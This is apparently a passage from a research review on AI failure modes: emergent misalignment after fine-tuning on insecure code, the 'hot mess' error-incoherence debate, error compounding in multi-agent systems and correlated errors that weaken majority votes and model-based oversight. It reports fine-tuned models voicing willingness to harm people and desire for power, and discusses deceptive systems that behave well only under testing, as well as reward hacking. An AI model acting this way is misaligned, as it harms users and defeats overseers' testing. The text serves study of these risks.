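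Two papers from January 2026 partly extend the finding. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) ranked answers by length in the same way. Without distractions, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks and for every model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) varied the number of reasoning attempts instead of their length. With several attempts per question, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy dropped by 3.7%, and it failed 23% of the easy problems it had solved with one attempt. No published study appears to have repeated Gema and colleagues' tasks on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models still lose accuracy on them.

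### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it was willing to harm people and wanted power. They called this emergent misalignment. The model was no less capable, but its behaviour had changed well beyond what the examples covered.

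The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and a separate language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. Because any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour somewhat worse, they compared the two copies' scores to isolate the effect of the insecure code.

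They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, and trained the open ones twice with different random starting conditions.

| Model | Parameters | Gap in the first run | Gap in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
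| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | None consistent | None consistent |

GPT-4o, which outsiders estimate has 200 billion parameters, had a gap of 2.38. Only two of the 12 open models had significant gaps in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and gap was 0.67, so size accounts for 45% of the variation in the gap.

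This is the clearest evidence in this area that a failure worsens with scale, but a few very large models produce most of the correlation. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, yet one has twice the average gap of the other. The Llama model has a larger average gap than a Qwen model more than three times its size. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, whatever their size. A lower average score can mean more bad answers or worse ones, so the correlation doesn't show that individual failures became more severe. An earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters found a weak tendency in the other direction that was not statistically significant.

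One explanation is underspecification. Training examples of flawed code without a warning fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "deceive people", and some models appear to learn a general disposition that includes the specific task. Schreiber and Goldstein found signs of this in two cases, where untruthfulness grew along with the coding skill from the start. More often, a model learned the task first and became misaligned only as training continued. They also cite a study by Giordani and colleagues, which found that misaligned models resemble the original model before its safety training. On that account, fine-tuning wears away the earlier alignment.

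On average, the open models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, which suggests stopping training early as a remedy. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, this would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. For GPT-4o, much gentler training removed 76.5% of the gap and kept 97.7% of the skill.

Stopping early worked less well when the training data were closer to the behaviour under test. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. The correlation with size rose to 0.90, and stopping early never both avoided the problem and kept 90% of the skill. Since some test questions also concern safety and harm, part of this effect is the trained behaviour itself rather than a surprising side effect.

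Researchers still produce the effect easily. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to questions outside the training topic in 26.8% of cases after medical fine-tuning, 34.5% after financial fine-tuning and 27.3% after sports fine-tuning. Researchers altered these models on purpose, so the results don't give a failure rate for commercial products. They do show why a developer who fine-tunes a model has to test it on unrelated questions too, since a model can learn its training task well and still give misaligned answers elsewhere.

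## Random errors and consistent errors

Models fine-tuned on medical data gave misaligned answers to about 27% of questions outside medicine. A model could reach this rate through consistent errors, going wrong every time on about a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, or through random errors, going wrong about a quarter of the time on every question. Trying again can fix random errors but not consistent ones.

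Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average squared error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average:

average of (answer − right answer)² = (average answer − right answer)² + average of (answer − average answer)²

error = squared bias + variance

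If a question has two possible answers, we can count the right one as 1 and the wrong one as 0. A model that is wrong with probability w then has an average answer of 1 − w. Its squared bias is w² and its variance is w × (1 − w). These add up to w, the error rate.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

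error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions / error summed over all questions

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times. Model X always gets the same two wrong and the other eight right. Model Y gets each question wrong 20% of the time.

| Sum over ten questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 |
| Variance | 0 | 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 |
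| Error | 2 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 / 2 = 0 | 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 |

Both models have an error rate of 20%, but none of X's error is random, while 80% of Y's is.

A model's error-incoherence can rise as the model improves. On a single two-answer question it equals 1 − w, where w is the model's chance of answering wrongly, so a model that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.5, and only a model that is usually right scores close to 1. If w drops from 60% to 30%, error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

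The split also needs a suitable measure of error. If a model's usual answer to a two-answer question is wrong, its other answer is right, so more variation means fewer mistakes. Hägele and colleagues therefore avoided plain counts of right and wrong answers when calculating error-incoherence. For multiple-choice tests they mainly used a logarithmic measure of error, which penalises a model more the less probability it gives to the right option. They report that squared error led to similar conclusions.

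### The survey behind the hypothesis

The paper builds on a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. A common fear is that a very intelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue a slightly wrong goal, with disastrous results. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that intelligence brings such consistency, since people are intelligent and often work against their own aims.

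To test this, he asked 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning to help. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked more intelligent were also ranked less coherent.

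Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. He also pointed out that people may find a clever entity's plans harder to follow and wrongly judge them incoherent.

Even if the hypothesis is right, incoherent agents can still be effective. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective. A footnote to the post restated the hypothesis in terms of bias and variance, and the 2026 paper tested it in those terms.

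### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They also trained small networks of their own.

| Test | Task | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers | The correct option |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions with multiple-choice answers | The correct option |
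| SWE-bench Verified | 500 reported problems in real software, which an agent must fix | The code passes every automatic check |
| Safety questions | Questions such as whether the model would object to being switched off | The answer labelled as safe |
| Toy optimiser | Imitating a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function | The lowest point |

The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from each language model, without retraining it. The answers varied because a model picks its words partly at random. On GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to those examples. They let the commercial models give a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty.

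They then sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took in SWE-bench, and divided them into equal groups. Groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence. In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

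The results on safety questions are less convincing. For the multiple-choice versions, the paper shows only the sets of questions with a noticeable trend, which makes the pattern look more regular than it was. The open-ended versions have no single right answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied, by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two safe answers that give different reasons would add to this variation, so more variation doesn't necessarily mean more error.

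Critics object that the length of reasoning may simply reflect difficulty, since models reason for longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length for that question. The shorter and longer halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half on both GPQA and SWE-bench.

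This comparison keeps the question fixed, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors more random. On some questions, short arguments may plausibly support only one option, while long arguments can support several. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. A model may also reason for longer when it has no clear idea of the answer, and the same uncertainty would make its answers vary.

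A related experiment suggests that long reasoning is more a symptom of random errors than a cause. When Hägele and colleagues set a larger reasoning budget, the models became more accurate, and error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. If extra reasoning made errors more random, error-incoherence should have risen. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to go back and correct itself. An attempt that runs unusually long without a larger budget may therefore be a useful warning sign, even if cutting it short wouldn't help.

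### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of scale using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent, so error-incoherence fell with size. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

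Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence can therefore rise while random errors become less common. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 on some hard questions, while a large model has 0.05 and 0.10. Total error then falls from 0.40 to 0.15 and variance halves, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

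On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3. Across the GPQA and MMLU results for Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions, because the analysis assumes that every key is correct. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly is still marked wrong on 1% of questions, and all of those errors are consistent. As models improve, these questions make up more of the remaining error, which pushes error-incoherence towards zero. The effect would be strongest on easy questions, where few other errors remain.

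Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with scale in the toy optimiser. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate the steps that a simple program takes towards the lowest point of a function. Each network then had to find that point itself, taking 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the target, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

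The variance here is the scatter of end points reached from different starting points, which differs from the variance measured in the language models. The networks always output their most probable next token, so repeated runs from the same point would have been identical. The smallest networks also strayed from the correct path and then stalled, which kept their variance low. Some of the rise in variance with size therefore comes from small networks getting stuck, not from large ones becoming erratic.

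### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism is a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). It accepts that the results on length are real but argues that the paper and its publicity rely on two meanings of "incoherence". In everyday language, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or pursues no stable goal, but the paper calls a model incoherent if its errors come mostly from variance, however few it makes. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, although it almost never fails. The post asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue harmful goals.

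The researchers accepted much of the criticism of the word "incoherence". One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, since they had not measured how many errors models make or whether the errors within one run are related. They revised the blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors, and adopted "error-incoherence" in much of the paper, though its abstract still uses "incoherence". They also toned down their claim that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals the models were not trained to pursue. The original post called the results evidence for this, and the revised post calls them "a piece of evidence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper.

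He did not concede the point about the model with very low bias. He replied that any wrong goal such a model pursued would differ from one run to the next, which would be much better than a consistent wrong goal.

A second disagreement is whether bias represents a wrong aim. The paper compares consistent errors to misalignment, but the critic points out that a model can also be consistently wrong because it lacks ability. The small networks that stalled had not adopted a different target. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this distinction confused him, but it affects what the results mean. Many consistent errors on a science test probably come from false beliefs, in which case a fall in bias reflects better knowledge rather than better aims. Goal misgeneralisation also produces consistent errors, which cannot be distinguished by this measure from errors caused by ignorance.

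The same distinction shows that the rise in error-incoherence with length was not inevitable, though its cause remains unclear. One commenter called the main finding obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are random, so the random share must rise. But ignorance can also produce consistent mistakes, as when larger models kept choosing "dog" because they missed the word "not". On a two-answer question, a higher error rate by itself even lowers error-incoherence, which equals 1 − w, where w is the error rate.

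The two sides also disagree about how scale affects error-incoherence. The critic argues that in most experiments it fell or stayed the same as models grew. The post originally said that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but its author corrected this after a commenter objected. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the paper's three main settings show a robust rise in incoherence. However, those two are the survey, which collected opinions, and the toy optimiser. The third, Qwen3 on MMLU, gave mixed results and is the only one that measured errors made by working language models. His more cautious statement, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, fits the evidence better.

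The most important dispute is about extrapolating to systems far more capable than people. The paper argues that a language model is by nature a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and that almost no possible dynamical systems pursue a fixed objective. The critic, borrowing from a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, answers that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds ones that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work hard for any such property. The critic notes that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that pursue long tasks reliably. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are trying to reduce the total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance.

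He also defended extrapolation, saying he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments. Scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's overall prediction error to its size, have often held from toy systems up to very large ones. But those laws describe total error. The direction of the trend in error-incoherence depends on the difficulty of the questions and the model family, so there is no single curve to extend. The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier.

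A deceptive system would be a particular problem for any such extrapolation. The critic means an AI that behaves well during testing and pursues its own aim later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the framework covers this case, since the system would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which is bias. That is true only if the measurements include occasions when the system acts on its aim. If the tests include only good behaviour and a few ordinary mistakes, they will show low bias and high error-incoherence whether or not the system is deceptive.

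A commenter on the critical post made a more modest case for the paper's relevance. If AI systems became highly capable before acquiring the right goals, their failures should be consistent, because a competent system with a wrong goal is unlikely to act at random. The finding that bias falls faster than variance is therefore some evidence against that scenario, though the commenter called it extremely weak.

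Hägele and colleagues themselves give a reason to expect consistent errors in future systems. Their tests have clear right answers, but many real tasks do not, and developers may train a model on an objective that differs from what they want. They call the resulting error a separate part of bias. More capable models may make fewer random errors and miss the training objective less often, but they would still follow the wrong objective where they learned one. The researchers therefore worry that this part of bias would become the main source of error, and they recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its developers did not intend.

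### What the split means for the size of mistakes

Error-incoherence doesn't measure severity, so a rise or fall in it doesn't show whether the average failure does more damage. The multiple-choice tests count every wrong option as equally wrong, and SWE-bench gives every failed check on a task the same weight. A model with random errors could occasionally delete a database, while a model with consistent errors could misspell the same name every time.

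The split can still affect how much harm accumulates, because random errors sometimes cancel out. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices and gets each one wrong by $1. If it always overcharges, the company's total is off by $10,000. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, the total is typically off by about $100. Each customer still gets a wrong bill, and many errors can't cancel at all. For example, deleting one file does not make up for deleting another.

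Repeated attempts can reduce random errors in a similar way. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected in theory, while bias stayed the same. Averaging five attempts would cut Model Y's variance on each question from 0.16 to 0.032 and its total error from 0.20 to 0.072, and a majority vote would help it further. Model X would gain nothing, because it would give the same wrong answers five times. Repetition also wouldn't correct a model that is wrong 80% of the time on a question, because its average answer would still be close to the wrong one.

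Repeated attempts can also help reviewers find errors. Suppose a company runs each model twice and has a person review every question on which the two answers differ. Model Y's answers differ on 32% of the questions and are both wrong on only 4%, so the rate of uncaught errors falls from 20% to 4%. Model X always gives the same answer both times, so its rate stays at 20%. The errors this check misses are therefore mostly consistent ones, even if most of the model's original errors were random. A company that relies on repetition could end up with far fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be much harder to catch.

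These methods, like Scout's choice among finished attempts, help only if the attempts do no harm. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that combining attempts may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible. An agent can instead draft an action several times, compare the drafts and carry out only one, but it has to do this before every risky step, which takes extra time and money.

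Developers can find consistent errors in advance more easily than random ones. One attempt at each question exposes both of Model X's weak points, and the developer can then send those two kinds of question to a person. A random error that occurs once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear in a test of a few hundred. Consistent errors are dangerous mainly on inputs that nobody tested, where every user with the same input gets the same wrong result.

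Even random errors may need different remedies, according to another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026). An agent may lose track of an instruction from much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or choose a harmful action despite having all the information, because its training left a gap. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, and giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. If either change stops the failure, that shows the cause. If neither does, the fault probably lies in the values the model learned in training.

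The post's author expects most random errors in long tasks to come from agents losing track of their instructions, but reports no measurements. This fits the failures in HORIZON, where agents sometimes forgot a constraint as tasks grew longer. If the prediction is right, some random errors would be easy to prevent even when an agent can't retry, because reminding it of a constraint before it acts has no side effects.

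## Errors passed between agents and shared by them

Many systems combine several agents, such as a planner that divides a job and workers that do the parts. Extra agents can catch mistakes, but they can also make them larger. One agent may build on an error in another's output, or several agents may make the same error without communicating.

Suppose a planning agent reads an online shop's refund policy and tells five worker agents the maximum refund. Each worker handles 200 requests a day. If the planner misreads the policy on 2% of days, the workers apply the wrong limit to all 1,000 requests on those days. If each worker instead reads the policy itself, with the same 2% risk and no link between their misreadings, at least one gets it wrong on 9.6% of days, affecting an average of 208 requests on those days. Mistakes are almost five times rarer when only the planner reads the policy, but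 they affect almost five times as many requests on average. Both designs therefore mishandle an average of 20 requests a day, and the expected harm is the same.

Separate readings spread the risk only if the workers misread independently. Five copies of one model will probably all interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way, in which case the shop again makes rare, large mistakes, as in the first design.

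### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), the best-known account of accidents in systems with many parts, grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there stuck open while a light in the control room led operators to believe it had closed. Each fault was small, but together they resulted in a partial meltdown.

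Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that combine two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, where each stage follows the last with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Nuclear plants have both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but its parts interact in simple ways, while a university is complex but usually has time to correct a mistake in one department. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, which can interact with the others in new ways.

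Agents that hand work directly to each other have both properties to some degree. Any later agent may read a file that an earlier one left, and the next agent may start within seconds. But Perrow's account fits only in part. His "system accident" involves several failures that interact unexpectedly, whereas a planner's wrong refund limit is one failure with a foreseeable path, a kind he classed separately. Software also allows more slack than a reactor, since developers can pause agents, save their state and rerun a step, at least until an agent does something irreversible. Perrow placed systems on his scheme by judgement, so it doesn't estimate how often accidents will happen or how large they will be. Researchers at Berkeley who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers replied that some organisations run such systems for long periods with very few accidents.

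### What happens when developers add agents

Perrow's warning about safety devices is fairly easy to test on agents, because researchers can add a checker and count the failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led from Google, compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents:

- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
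- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, an agent that directs the others, assigns work to three agents and checks what they return.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

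| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Reported "error amplification" | 1 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The amplification factor of 17 in the last row is an estimate, from the text of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Failures themselves cannot have multiplied by 17, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks. The researchers estimate that the failure rate rose by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table imply an even smaller rise. The factor of 17 is also hard to reconcile with other results in the study, because independent agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent and had no coordination failures. The amplification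 factor didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

If n agents each do one part of a job, each part fails with probability p, and nobody checks the parts, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than n × p. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this limit and treats the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as broadly consistent with it. But three agents can multiply failures by at most three, so 17.2 must measure something else. If p is 10%, a job split among three unchecked agents fails 27% of the time. If a checker catches 80% of their errors and has them repaired, the job fails 6% of the time.

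The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Work in a text terminal | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The financial tasks suited a team because agents could research a company's filings, news and operations in parallel, whereas crafting in Minecraft is a chain of dependent steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither step needed its own agent, and it used much of its budget on messages.

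Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents help little or not at all once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks, and they call this their most robust finding. If so, adding agents will help less as models improve. However, the p-value they cite (0.004) is for a different term in their statistical model, and that term shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. In the same test, which allows for results on the same benchmark being related, the term for the claim itself has p = 0.105. The 45% rule did hold for 15 of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, each tested on only 20 tasks.

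Checking also changed the kinds of mistakes agents made. In 16–25% of cases, single agents left out facts they had already established, and the centralised arrangement cut this to 8%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, appeared in 1.8% of cases in the centralised arrangement, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement, which had the most ways to communicate. This fits Perrow's warning that added safeguards bring new ways to fail. The study is evidence only about error rates, because these figures do not measure how much harm the failures did.

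### Why teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty verification. Experts identified the 14 kinds by reading records of runs, and a language model then labelled more records. The resulting collection has more than 1,600 labelled records from seven popular frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

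Many failures in multi-agent systems do not require a second agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the taxonomy to its own agents, attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents, but 13.2 percentage points of that are cases where an agent's action contradicted its own reasoning. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring its input together account for only 2.7% of failures, while skipped or incorrect verification accounts for 17.3%. These figures suggest that a team's failures are mostly ordinary agent mistakes that go uncaught.

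Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not be enough, because even skilled individuals fail in a badly organised group. They also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these changes did not solve the problem by themselves.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases that show how an error can come to seem more credible as it passes between agents, which in this study were estimating the probabilities of events. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's views, and a correct minority view gave way to the majority. A user who saw only the final answer could not have detected either problem.

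Larger models may yield to each other more readily. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that they write more persuasive justifications, reach near-total consensus and rarely correct one another, while small models stay more independent. This conflicts somewhat with a study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, in which teams that checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average.

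### How shared errors weaken a vote

A common safeguard is to have several agents answer separately and take the majority. If three agents each err 10% of the time independently, and a wrong majority needs at least two errors, then

probability of a wrong majority = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors are shared by all three. All three then fail together on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each errs independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The majority is wrong on all of the 5% and on 0.8% of the rest, or about 5.8% of questions overall.

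| Number of agents | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding more voters cannot bring the error rate below the shared 5%. The errors that remain are also harder to catch, as with repeated attempts by one model. When errors are independent, only 4% of the three agents' wrong majorities are unanimous, so a person who reviews every split vote would see the other 96% and miss one error per 1,000 questions. When half the errors are shared, 87% of wrong majorities are unanimous, and the same reviewer would miss 50 errors per 1,000 questions.

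### Whether more capable models share more errors

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

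Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and, in the larger set, for design. Their regression for the first set implies that two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two models one standard deviation above average do so about 74% of the time.

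Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity score of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, as with the annotators' scores. On two-answer questions, any two of the three agents, which share half their errors, would score 0.47. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

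As with error-incoherence, wrong answer keys might account for some of both trends, because they cause a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. On questions with wrong keys, good models would all give the correct answer and be marked as making the same error.

A broader objection is that models fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published analysis of 27,842 questions, found a median similarity of 0.498 between models. After Zinner used a statistical model to adjust for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, the median correlation between models' failures was −0.018, practically zero. Only 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common for the comparison. When he gave ten models 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation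 of 0.068 remained.

The adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has learned the same false belief, it counts the question as hard and removes the shared error it is meant to detect. Two findings also suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models tend to pick the same wrong answer, whereas difficulty alone would leave them guessing among the wrong answers. However, a question with a tempting wrong answer could still mislead models that have little else in common.

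The reason agents fail on the same questions hardly affects how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose that 90% of questions are easy, with a 5% error rate, and 10% are hard, with a 55% error rate. Each agent then errs on 10% of questions, and on any given question the agents err independently. Three agents still produce a wrong majority 6.4% of the time, slightly more often than when they share half their errors. The reason matters more for catching the errors. In this example, at least one agent dissents in about three-quarters of the wrong majorities, so disagreement is still a useful warning, which it mostly isn't when errors come from a shared flaw.

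Shared errors also make models worse at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had language models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. If a company replaces human reviewers with a model similar to the one doing the work, more errors could get through even though the model doing the work has not changed.

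Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring to see how shared judgements affect applicants. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every exclusion is an error. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one firm can still get an interview elsewhere, unless all 20 firms make the same mistake.

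### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the main counterexample to the idea that more parts mean larger mistakes. The system it describes solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves the disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would have counted as failure. Single models attempting the whole puzzle had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

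The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed that answer on. If an answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the chance that the vote is right, with a required lead of k votes, is

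1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Raising this probability to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run, as in the independent-step formula. With a 1% error rate and no voting, a perfect run of a million steps is practically impossible. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability at this scale takes far less voting than one might expect.

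The result depends on strong assumptions. The researchers defined the steps in advance and supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each position fitted into a short message, so no call needed a record of the earlier moves. The system could also compare answers exactly and discard wrong ones without consequences. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to study whether language models can execute long tasks.

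Most importantly, the right answer must be at least as likely as any wrong one at every step. If the model chose the same wrong move 60% of the time at just one step, voting with a lead of three would raise the chance of error at that step to 77%. Some errors were shared even in this simple puzzle. The first two answers were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced such errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 for short answers to about one in ten for very long ones.

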